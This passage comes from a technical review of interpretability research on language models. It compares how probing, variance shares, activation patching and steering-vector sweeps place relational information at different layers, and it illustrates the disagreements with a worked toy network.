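A high mode fraction for a pairwise term is weak evidence that the model has computed a relation in order to use it. The variance share is better evidence in these experiments, and ablation is conclusive.

### From hours to months

If the offset is abstract, "three later" should have the same representation for months and hours. The researchers wrote matching prompts about clock times and inserted the A–B vectors from these into the month prompts, matching hour 1 with January and so on. The transplanted vectors restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the originals. Steering also worked when the target offset's vector came from the hour prompts, again mostly in the middle layers. The steering result is better evidence for a shared representation of the offset, because a transplant matches the exact pair while the steering vector carries only the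 difference.

In the Llama models, moving vectors from hours to months improved performance over the unmodified model, but moving them from months to hours reduced it. Months are also conventionally numbered from 1 to 12, so the shared code could represent numbers more than time. Three-way terms transferred much less reliably between domains, but they did better after the researchers rotated one domain's vectors to line up with the other's. This suggests that the models use similar structures for the answer but store them in different directions.

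The order of events was the same in all seven models tested, which have 3 to 24 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. It was also the same for weekdays and musical notes. Removing the A–B term always hurt at an earlier layer than removing the three-way term. In the Gemma models, the change from one to the other was spread over several layers, so a single boundary such as "17 to 18" describes them less well.

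These results all concern relations with an exact arithmetic answer that fits in one token. The design is hard to extend to "opposite of", because any two months have an offset but most pairs of adjectives aren't opposites. The number of prompts also grows quickly, from 1,728 with three months to 20,736 with four. The measurements cover only the last token, so the model could have worked out the offset much earlier, at the position of B, which comes after A. Layers 15 to 17 would then be where the model uses the result at the end of the prompt.

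### Objects and relations in images

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The model receives two sample images with the same nonsense name, each showing, for example, three shapes in the pattern small, large, small. It then has to choose which of two new images shares that name. One repeats the pattern with new objects, while the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern.

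Their first measurement is representational similarity analysis, which compares activations and needs no trained probe. At every layer, the researchers took the activation at the last token of each image and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of activations. They then correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns. Both samples resemble the image with the same arrangement in the relational pattern and the image with the same objects in the object pattern.

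In Qwen3.5-4B, the object pattern fitted better in the early layers, and the relational pattern overtook it at a depth of about 0.45. The crossing came at about 0.30 in the larger Qwen3.5-9B and never occurred in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which chose the relational image exactly half the time. The crossing is real, but the method exaggerates it a little because the two ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5, so a better fit to one tends to produce a worse fit to the other.

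To get causal evidence, the researchers patched one attention head at a time in Gemma-4-26B, at the position where the model gives its answer. A head in layer 12 stood out for favouring the object match, and one in layer 28, at about 95% of depth, for favouring the relational match. In Gemma-4-31B, which has 60 layers, the strongest relational head was in layer 58 and the main object heads were in layers 30 and 31.

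Similarity analysis locates the relation in the lower half of the network, while patching locates it almost at the top. The change of model and token position may explain some of this gap, although the prompt pairs may matter more. Both runs used the same relation, but the relational match was image A in one and image B in the other. A head that only passed on the choice "A" would have a strong effect in this test. The layer 28 result is therefore better evidence of where the model selects an answer than of where it detects the small, large, small pattern.

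These heads may also matter beyond the original task. Switching off the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on that task to chance. It also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles whose answers are coloured grids, more than switching off three random heads did. But the relational heads are close to the output, so they could matter for many kinds of answer. With the three heads still off, the model returned to 100% on the original task when it reasoned in writing before answering, so it has another way to use the relation.

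### Six changes to a sentence

Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, examined relations between sentences. A model reads a premise, such as a company hiring three new engineers, and a hypothesis, such as the company hiring new engineers, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers changed the hypothesis in one of six ways, with 300 pairs for each: negation, an antonym ("fired" for "hired"), a different quantifier, a more general term, a more specific term, or a different member of the same category.

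They subtracted the last token's activation for the original sentence from the one for the changed sentence and trained a classifier to tell from this difference which change had been made. In the residual stream, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer was 94% to 99.9%, compared with 17% by chance. To measure selectivity, they also found the four directions in which the differences for each kind of change varied most, then compared how strongly the differences for that kind and for the other five kinds projected onto these directions.

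The two measurements named very different layers in three of the four models:

| Model | Layers | Best decoding | Highest selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 12 | 27 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 7 | 31 |

Decoding accuracy rose early and then levelled off, so the layer estimates from decoding are not very precise. With the logit lens, evidence for the right label peaked at relative depths of 0.86 to 0.94. In most of the models, these peaks were closer to the depths found by selectivity than to those found by decoding.

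In a third test, steering, the researchers added a vector for one type of change to the model's representation of the original sentence and counted how often the model switched to the label that this change should produce. The average difference vector for negation switched 96% of Phi-3's answers, and the one for antonyms switched all of Qwen2.5-3B's. Success varied widely between changes and models, and for antonyms in Qwen2.5-3B a vector along the main direction of variation had no effect. These figures are the best over all layers, but the researchers don't report which layers produced them, so the results don't show whether decoding or selectivity better predicts where steering works.

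In Gemma-3-4B, steering almost never worked, although decoding reached 99.9%. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can represent a change clearly without being easy to steer along it. A simpler explanation may be that the steering vectors were too short for Gemma. They scaled the vectors to a length of 5, 10 or 20 in every model, but Gemma's activations are much larger. At Gemma's most selective layer, the average squared projection of a real change was about 1,880, which corresponds to a length of roughly 43, compared with about 3 to 13 in the other three models. The longest steering vector was therefore longer than a real change in those models, but less than half as long in Gemma. Testing longer vectors would show whether this is why steering failed.

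It is also uncertain whether successful steering transferred the change or only the label. Negation, antonyms and quantifiers all produced the label "contradiction" in these data, and the other three changes all produced "neutral". Directions related to the label accounted for 88% of the variance in the differences. When the researchers compared only changes with the same label, decoding accuracy fell to 54% for contradictions and 66% for neutral cases, against a chance level of 33%. The models therefore represent the changes differently, but a vector that only pushed towards "contradiction" would have passed the steering test for negation.

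The relation and the label had separate peaks in some cases. In Qwen2.5-3B's residual stream, a classifier for the change worked best at a depth of 0.40 and one for the label at 0.97. The peaks were not separate in Gemma.

### Keeping several relations apart

A text can contain several relations. For example, a table might have been manufactured in Australia and designed in Germany, while a brush was manufactured and designed elsewhere. To answer a question about the brush, a model must track which country goes with which object and relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked for this information in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using short stories with three entities and four relations.

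A regression on the activation at each country's token predicted two numbers, the entity's place and the relation's place in the order of introduction. If the story introduces "designed in" second, every country of design has relation number 2. Two to five directions in the activation were enough for near-perfect predictions, and when plotted, the countries formed a rough grid with entities along one side and relations along the other. In both models, the signal was strongest at about layers 10 to 20, with a peak at or near layer 15.

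Here the method locates something closer to a numbered slot than to the relation "designed in". Word order doesn't fully explain the result, since the grid stayed largely intact when the researchers shuffled the order of later entities' relations. Relations with similar meanings also lay close together in the grid.

Dai and colleagues then changed the activations along these directions. Moving a country's activation away from its place on the grid made the model less likely to give that country as the answer, while changes in random directions had little or no effect. In another test, they gave the model an example pair that implied a relation and asked it for another entity's matching item. Shifting the example's relation number by one raised the score of the answer for the next relation and lowered the score of the original answer.

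These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the grid, but they don't provide a second estimate of the layer, because the researchers chose layers 10 to 20 for patching after seeing that decoding worked best there. The interventions could have worked equally well at layer 8 or 22. Comparing how decoding and patching locate the grid requires applying both at every layer, as the months study did with its measurements.

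### The layers side by side

In Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, three results fall at or near layer 15. The months' offset accounts for its largest share of the variance at that layer, and the entity–relation grid is easiest to decode there. In Bhattacharyya and Wein's experiments, patching the last token at about the same layer reversed cause and contrast. The match is suggestive, but the grid was measured at words inside the text and the other two at the last token, so the results may reflect different steps in the computation.

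| Study | Model | Measurement | Layers named | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* | Llama-3.1-8B | Offset: variance share, ablation, steering | Peak at 15; 15–17; 15–17 | Close agreement |
| | | Offset: mode fraction | High from early layers to the end | Parts from the other three after about 17 |
| | | Answer: all four measurements | From about 17–18 | Close agreement |
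| Minegishi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | Similarity analysis | Relation overtakes objects at depths 0.45 and 0.30 | Much earlier than head patching |
| | Gemma-4-26B | Head patching | 28 (depth about 0.95) | Different model, position and contrast |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | Decoding | 9, 12, 31 and 7 | Agrees with selectivity only in Phi-3 |
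| | | Selectivity | 25, 27, 30 and 31 | Mostly nearer the logit lens peak |
| | | Steering | None named | Works in three models, fails in the one with the best decoding |
| Dai and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Decoding | 10–20, peak near 15 | Patching confirms use at these layers |
| | | Patching | 10–20, chosen from decoding | No independent estimate of depth |

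## What steering at each layer in turn shows

Steering directly tests which layers are best to steer, but it has also produced the sharpest disagreement about layers. Two studies from April 2026 steered Llama-3.1-8B on simple word and fact tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that vectors work best in the first quarter of the network, while Billa (2026) found that they work only in the late layers. Both studies built their vectors from averages, but over different prompts, which explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

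### How a steering sweep works

A sweep applies the common recipe for steering vectors, called difference of means, at every layer $l$. The researcher subtracts the average activation for prompts without the wanted behaviour from the average for prompts with it, usually at the last token:

$$v_l = \bar h_l^{+} - \bar h_l^{-}$$

The researcher then runs the model on new prompts, adds $\alpha v_l$ at layer $l$, and records how much the output changes in the intended direction. The researcher tries several strengths $\alpha$ at every layer and usually takes the best result at each layer as the layer profile.

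What the vector contains depends on the two sets. Suppose they apply "opposite of" and "synonym of" to the same arguments. In the notation used for variance shares, the argument effects cancel and the interactions average to zero, which leaves

$$v_l = \rho_{\text{opposite}} - \rho_{\text{synonym}}$$

In the earlier two-by-two example, this vector is (2, 0, 0). Adding it to the activation for "synonym of hot", (−1, 2, −1), gives (1, 2, −1), whereas the activation for "opposite of hot" is (1, 2, 1). The vector corrects the first number, the relation, but leaves the third, the interaction, unchanged. If the model's answer depends on the interaction, steering fails even though the vector estimates the relation effect perfectly.

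Now suppose one set contains prompts whose answer is "cold" and the other contains prompts with other answers. The vector then contains whatever the "cold" prompts have in common, including the answer, arguments such as "hot", and any relation that is more frequent among those prompts.

When each layer has its own steering vector, the effect of steering at a layer depends on the quality of its vector as well as on how later layers respond. Adding the same vector at each layer in turn avoids this, but activations tend to grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less in later layers.

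### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that a single vector can make a model apply a relation. They gave GPT-J many prompts that each listed pairs of opposites and ended with a new word, and averaged the last token's activation across them. When they added this average at layer 12 to a prompt without examples, the model produced the opposite of the new word 24.3% of the time.

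To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the relation. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer followed any rule, and then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{score}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, } a \text{ replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

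They averaged each head's score over many tasks and kept the ten best heads in GPT-J, most of which were in the early-middle layers. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. There is no second set of prompts whose mean could be subtracted, so this is not a difference of means, although Nadaf calls it one.

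Todd and colleagues added these vectors about a third of the way up the layers. In GPT-J, this raised average accuracy over six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the simple average activation instead gave 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

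The vector for opposites could even override a relation in the prompt. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where x stands for a real word, GPT-J gave an opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector and 53% of the time with it. This is good evidence that the vector specifies "opposite of" and doesn't just make the model answer.

Function vectors worked best when added at early-middle layers and much less well at late ones. The same vector makes an equal direct contribution to the output from any layer, so it must work mainly through what later layers compute from it, as Todd and colleagues conclude. Activations also grow from layer to layer, which could explain part of the decline.

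But a function vector contains more than the relation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from prompts with English examples, prompts with examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. They then tried to steer Llama 3.1 70B towards opposites on prompts that mixed opposites with French translations. For "salty", the vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely.

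The paper also tests "concept vectors", built from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. These raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. They were weaker than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. The heads behind the two kinds of vector lie in similar layers, but the two sets of top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models. A layer profile therefore can't show whether a vector carries the relation in a general form or in a form tied to one format.

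### Early layers or late ones

Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including opposites, plurals, past tenses and capitals, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". For each layer and template, Nadaf calculated a steering vector by taking the average last-token activation after 15 correct demonstrations and subtracting the average after 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf then added the vector to the model's activations on prompts without demonstrations, at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and counted correct answers.

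In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised accuracy on opposites from 46% to 74%, close to the 76% it reached with five examples. Accuracy rose from 50% to 89% on past tenses and from 8% to 67% on capitals. These figures are averages over the eight templates, each at its best layer and strength, so they are somewhat optimistic. For past tenses, plurals and capitals in Llama, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas correct answers appeared in the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32.

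Billa used the five prompt families described earlier, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. In each family, one answer was the target. The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with that answer minus the average for the rest. Billa added this vector to the activations for those other prompts and measured the change in the target's probability. At layer 13, the middle of the network, the change was zero in four families and 0.006 in arithmetic.

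| | Nadaf | Billa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast behind the vector | Correct and incorrect demonstrations of one task | Prompts with the target answer and prompts with other answers |
| Prompts steered | Name the relation, contain no demonstrations | Have a different correct answer |
| Success | Each prompt gets its own correct answer | The target becomes more probable on every prompt |
| Best steering layers | 2–8 of 32 (three tasks in Llama) | 22–24 of 26 (five families in Gemma) |
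| Logit lens finds answers | 28–32 | From about 18, most often at 23–25 |

Across Gemma's 26 layers, the effect of steering rose and fell with logit lens accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the family. Both quantities increase with depth, which alone would produce a correlation, but a weaker correlation (0.51 for all families together) remained after Billa controlled for layer number. For arithmetic, geography and sequences, the correlation was also positive in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree.

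Billa turns this into a diagnostic called the Linear Accessibility Profile. At each layer, it measures logit lens accuracy, how much better a small trained network does than the lens, and how strongly the output reacts to random changes. Lens accuracy is the main predictor. If it never exceeds 5% at any layer, Billa advises against expecting difference-of-means steering to work. If it exceeds 10%, Billa recommends steering at the layer where it is highest.

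The reasoning behind this is roughly linear. If $C$ stands for the final normalisation and output matrix, then adding a vector $d$ near the end of the network gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering makes the target token more probable if that token has a high score in $C(d)$. Steering worked with a vector separating Europe from Asia, where the target ranked third among about 256,000 tokens in $C(d)$. It did almost nothing with a vector separating odd from even numbers, where the target ranked below 13,000th.

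### Relation vectors and answer vectors

The two results may differ because Nadaf's vectors carry the relation and Billa's carry the answer. A relation has to be added early enough for later layers to apply it, while an answer can be added near the end. In the earlier equation for steering, Billa's vectors would then act mainly through the direct term $\alpha v$, and Nadaf's mainly through the responses of the later layers.

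The way each study counts success strongly supports the part about answers. One of Billa's vectors raises the probability of "thin" on every prompt in its family, whether the prompt asks for an opposite, a plural or a past tense. A vector for "opposite of" wouldn't do this, and the experiment didn't test for one. So the late steering peak locates the answer, as the logit lens peak does for this family.

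Nadaf's vectors, by contrast, can't consist mainly of a single answer. The past tense task has 90 verbs, and a push towards any one past tense form would be wrong for nearly all of them. The calendar study independently supports the order. In the same Llama model, steering the offset worked best at layers 15 to 17, and steering the answer began to work at layer 18.

One of Billa's own experiments also fits this account. It used a vector for refusing harmful requests, which is a behaviour rather than a single answer. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, this vector worked from layer 8 onwards. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a similar 16-layer model, steering the model to say "Paris" instead of "London" had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13.

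It is less certain that Nadaf's vectors carry a relation. Every template names the relation, in both the extraction and test prompts. The words "opposite of" appear after both correct and incorrect demonstrations, so most of what they contribute cancels in the subtraction. What remains could be "opposite of", inferred from the correct pairs, or something more general, such as a signal that the demonstrations follow the stated rule or that the next words should be a short, direct answer. Any of these would help a model whose prompt already names the relation.

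The templates may also provide a relation signal. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from other kinds of task prompt as well as worked examples. If "The opposite of {X} is" produces such a vector by itself, steering with a second vector would strengthen a relation already present.

Nadaf moved vectors between templates. For opposites in base Llama, accuracy was 74% both within and across templates, and the style of the template made no significant difference in any model. So the vectors aren't tied to one wording. But all these transfers stayed within a task, so they don't show whether a vector carries the relation "opposite of" or just makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Adding the vector for opposites to "A synonym for hot is" at each layer would be a better test. Todd and colleagues got a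 positive result in a similar test, but they used a different kind of vector and added it at only one layer.

The wording of the prompts may also help explain why steering worked best at such early layers in Nadaf's tests. In the patching experiments on Mistral-7B, transplanting a relation rarely worked before layer 9, probably because later layers could still pick up a different relation from the prompt. In Nadaf's tests, the prompt and the vector express the same relation, so the prompt doesn't override a vector added early. Layers 2 to 8 may therefore be too early for replacing the relation in a prompt with a different one.

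### How firm the layer numbers are

Nadaf also used activation patching, which gives higher layers than steering. Nadaf steered two runs with vectors from different templates, then replaced the state of one run with the state from the other. This worked best at layers 12 to 18 in Llama. Nadaf describes this range as overlapping substantially with the best steering layers, but the only best steering layers given for Llama are 2 to 8. The appendix gives layers 12 to 18 for the base model and 24 to 32 for the instruction-tuned one. It repeats the claim of an overlap but has no table of best steering layers, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

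Both results could still be correct. A vector added at layer 4 stays in the residual stream and influences every later layer, so a patch at layer 15 can transfer what the model has computed from it. But in that case the patching result doesn't confirm where steering works best, although Nadaf interprets it as confirmation.

The claim that steering can succeed where the logit lens fails also needs qualifying. Nadaf counted a method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. Four of the ten came from base Llama: capitals, first letters, object colours and hypernyms. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, in which the model answered only 8%, 17%, 3% and 4% of these prompts correctly, respectively, so the lens was unlikely to find the correct answers.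 Hypernyms also count as a success for steering only because one template reached 40%, while the average over templates was 8.5%.

For the steered runs, the lens scores and steering accuracy don't match. In the first-letter task, the correct token was among the lens's top ten for at most 3.5% of prompts at any layer, yet steering was correct 28% to 46% of the time, depending on the template. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own output, so the two scores must be measuring different things. The lens score covers only the next token, whereas a steered answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the first three generated tokens (five in most tasks). A single letter can easily appear there by chance. These figures are therefore poor evidence that steering has no effect visible through the lens. They don't affect the comparison between steering layers.

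As further evidence that the vectors aren't answers, Nadaf notes that projecting them onto the vocabulary gave meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". This is weak evidence, because in early layers the projection often gives nonsense whatever the vector contains.

Billa's results have a different weakness, which is that some of the vectors rest on very few prompts:

| Family | Target | Prompts with target | Best layer | Layer chosen by lens | Effect at best layer | Effect at layer 24 |
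| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | November | 10 | 24 | 24 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word transform | thin | 4 | 23 | 24 | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| Analogy | dark | 3 | 24 | 24 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 9 | 74 | 23 | 23 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | Spanish | 56 | 22 | 25 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

The two families closest to "opposite of" are word transform, with four target prompts, and analogy, with three. An average over so few prompts retains much of their wording and arguments. Billa reports these two sweeps only for Gemma-2-2B. In a separate analysis, the word transform vector had an effect of 0.386 at layer 24, not 0.243. The late peak is plausible for any answer, but these two families add little evidence for it.

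The lens picks the best layer, or one with practically the same effect, in four of the five families. In geography, it picks the final layer and achieves 0.1% of the best effect. Billa also reports a comparison that leaves out the final layer, on the grounds that the lens behaves unusually there, in which the lens succeeds in all five families. However, always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, would have achieved 79% of the best effect for geography, 92% for arithmetic and over 99% for the rest. The best layers are so close together that this experiment can't show much advantage for the lens over a fixed rule.

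The diagnostic is better supported as a predictor of which answers a researcher can steer at all. Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and balanced the number of prompts. In each of five models, 23 or 24 families had steering results, and a family's highest lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from families where both were near zero. Among families with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and 0.84 or more in the other three models. For "hot" and "cold" in Gemma, lens accuracy peaked at 11% and steering moved the probability by only 0.024.

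### Sweeps in more models

A sweep always returns a best layer, even if steering doesn't work at any layer. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) shows this with a direction for explaining things by analogy. To find the direction, Xu subtracted the average activations for prompts such as "Explain [concept] technically" from those for prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy", then steered with it at each layer in turn in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance, and Xu chose the best layer by the harmonic mean of the three scores.

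In the base versions of Gemma-2, scores were low and nearly flat across layers, so the highest-scoring layers (2, 5 and 0) don't indicate where the direction is useful. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 18 raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Asking for an analogy in the prompt scored higher, at 4.54.

Xu also compared the analogy direction at neighbouring layers. It changes quickly in the lower layers and then settles, and Xu describes the best steering layers as near this transition. For the instruction-tuned models, "near" is generous:

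| Model | Layers | Best steering layer (depth) | Direction settles (depth) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 9 (0.35) | 20 (0.77) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 (0.43) | 28 (0.67) |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 16 (0.35) | 24 (0.52) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 19 (0.59) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 24 (0.86) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 24 (0.50) | 32 (0.67) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 25 (0.39) | 46 (0.72) |

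The best layer for steering always comes 6 to 21 layers before the direction settles, so a researcher who waited for it to settle would steer too late. An exploratory analysis in the appendix instead puts the best layer for Gemma-2-9B at 29, right at the transition, but that result rests on small counts of words such as "imagine", with three at layer 29 and two at the layers on either side.

These depths fit the idea that instructions work best when they enter well before the last layer. But the direction represents a style of explanation, not a relation between words such as "hot is to cold as big is to small". Xu also added the vector at every token, so the layers aren't directly comparable with those from last-token steering. At high strength, the original vector made Gemma repeat the word "Imagine" until Xu removed the part of the vector that pointed towards that word.

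Function vectors for word relations don't have a stable best layer across models either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them at every layer on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capitals and translations, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With settings close to the original ones, only 20% of the model and task combinations reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples give. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised this to 52%, but nearly a quarter of combinations still didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy.

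The best layer for steering varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models steering had no effect at any layer. But a sweep may fail because of how the vector was built. For capitals in Mistral-7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. With the usual small number of heads, the sweep would have found no effect at any layer, and a researcher might have concluded that no layer uses the relation.

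Nadaf's results look more favourable partly because of the study's threshold for success. Nadaf counts a combination that gives correct answers 11% of the time as a success, but it would usually be a failure by the standard of Da Silva and colleagues.

### Moving several positions at once

Steering with a single vector may also fail because the relation lies in how several tokens differ from one another. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) studies prompts that list an 8 × 8 grid, in which YES or NO marks whether each row item is linked to each column item. The clean prompt links every row to the column with the same number, while the corrupted prompt links several rows to the same column, which changes the correct answer.

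At layer 5, Kobrosly moved the activations of the YES and NO tokens from their corrupted values towards their clean ones. Shifting all of them by the difference between the clean and corrupted averages recovered 0.2% of the gap in the model's answer for Llama with 70 billion parameters and 0.3% with 405 billion. Keeping the average fixed and restoring only the arrangement of the activations around it recovered almost the whole gap in both models. Shuffling the clean activations among the same tokens recovered only 14% and 9%, respectively.

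The contrast with the average is not very surprising. The design suggests that the two grids contain equally many YES markers, in which case their averages are nearly the same and shifting one to the other changes very little. At layer 5, the activations also probably still represent mainly the words YES and NO, so restoring their arrangement is close to editing the prompt. The result still shows a limit of difference-of-means steering, because adding one vector to every marker can't change which rows are linked to which columns. It doesn't show which layer is best, since Kobrosly intervened only at layer 5.

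## Why the measurements point to different layers

Probes, variance shares, swaps and steering can point to different layers for the same relation without any of them being wrong. This is easy to show in a network small enough to work out by hand, but hard in a real model because nobody knows for certain what each layer does.

### A network with known contents

A hypothetical six-layer network handles two relations and two arguments. The relation $r$ and the argument $c$ are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the correct answer is the product $rc$. If the arguments are "hot" (+1) and "cold" (−1), then $r = -1$ works like "opposite of", because it turns each word into the other, and $r = +1$ works like "the same as".

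The vector at the last token has three numbers. Layer 1 writes the argument into the second number with size 2. Layer 2 writes the relation into the first with size 1. Layer 4 reads both and writes the answer into the third with size 3. The other layers add nothing, and no layer erases anything. The sign of the third number after layer 6 is the network's answer. The states are therefore

$$h_1 = (0, 2c, 0), \qquad h_2 = h_3 = (r, 2c, 0), \qquad h_4 = h_5 = h_6 = (r, 2c, 3rc)$$

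A probe for the relation needs only the first number, so its accuracy is at chance after layer 1 and perfect after each of layers 2 to 6.

The three numbers are uncorrelated and average zero, so their variances add. The relation's share of the variance is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20 after layers 2 and 3, and 1/(1 + 4 + 9) = 0.07 from layer 4 onwards.

Replacing the first number with the one from a run with the opposite relation flips the answer if the swap is made after layer 2 or 3, because layer 4 then multiplies the argument by the wrong relation. From layer 4 onwards the swap has no effect, because the answer is already in the third number and no later layer reads the first. Replacing the whole state with one from a run with the opposite relation and the same argument flips the answer from layer 2 onwards. At layers 2 and 3 it does this by replacing the relation, and from layer 4 by replacing the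 answer.

Finally, the difference-of-means vector for the answer +1 is the mean state for that answer minus the mean state for the answer −1. The answer +1 comes from two combinations, $r = c = 1$ and $r = c = -1$. Before layer 4, the states for these two average to zero, and so do the states for the answer −1, so the vector is zero. From layer 4 on, the vector is (0, 0, 6), and adding it to a state whose third coordinate is −3 changes that coordinate to +3.

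| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a probe for the relation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance share of the relation | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Does swapping only the relation flip the answer? | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Does swapping the whole state flip the answer? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
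| Length of the answer vector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A researcher could correctly report layer 2, layer 4 or layer 6 from this table, depending on which row they read.

### Information that stays after its last use

The probe's profile is flat because nothing removes the relation once layer 4 has used it. Real models also carry information that they no longer use or never used, like the regular but inert terms in the calendar study.

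*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) offers a possible case from AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling a series of software tools. A probe could read one relation between calls, namely which earlier call a later one depends on. Patching the earlier call's activations shifted the probe's reading, and the shift was still there at a later point that the researchers had not patched. Yet the agent's next call never changed in either of two model families. The shifts were tiny, however, at most 0.016 in the probe's readout, so a stronger intervention might have changed the agent's behaviour.

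### Vectors that work at different layers

In the toy network, the difference-of-means vector for the relation is (2, 0, 0) from layer 2 onwards. Adding it to a prompt with $r = -1$ flips the answer if it is added after layer 2 or 3, but has no effect later. The answer vector works only from layer 4. No layer works for both vectors, even though they are computed the same way and change the same output. Nadaf's early steering peak and Billa's late one look much like this pattern.

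The answer vector starts late because of when it can be extracted, even though early layers can accept it. The vector (0, 0, 6), extracted from layer 4 and added after layer 1, stays in the stream until the end, where it outweighs the −3 that layer 4 writes. The relation vector from layer 2 also works when added after layer 1, before the network has written the relation. This may partly explain why function vectors work at such early layers.

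### Changing totals

The relation's component has size 1 throughout, but its variance share drops from 0.20 to 0.07 because the total variance grows, as in the earlier two-by-two example. Here the share drops just as the network stops needing the relation, because the arrival of the answer causes both changes. The two won't always coincide. If layer 3 wrote another detail about the argument into a fourth number, with size 4, the share would already fall to 1/21, or 0.05, after layer 3, even though swapping the relation at that point would still flip the answer.

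Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent the time span a prompt is about, from one day to 500 years. For each of ten spans, they averaged the last token's activations and projected the average onto a probe's direction. At every depth, the position along this direction rose roughly with the logarithm of the time span. The average $R^2$ was above 0.90 in every model, and the fit mostly stayed level or improved towards the output.

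The slope of that line, relative to the scale of the activations, peaked in the early to middle layers and then declined. Activations grew 10 to 100 times longer over the depth of the models. The distances between the ten averages also grew, but after the peak they grew more slowly than the activations. A researcher who chose a layer by the fit would pick a late one, much later than the layer with the highest relative slope.

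### Other positions and backup routes

The toy network has only one position. In a network with several, each position has its own profile across the layers, and a measurement at the wrong position can be misleading at every layer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching point to different layers in vision transformers that count objects. These models divide an image into regions, keep a vector for each, and predict from an extra position called the CLS token. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for regions with objects changed the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes on the same regions were more than 90% accurate, but patching them no longer changed the prediction, while patching the CLS token did.

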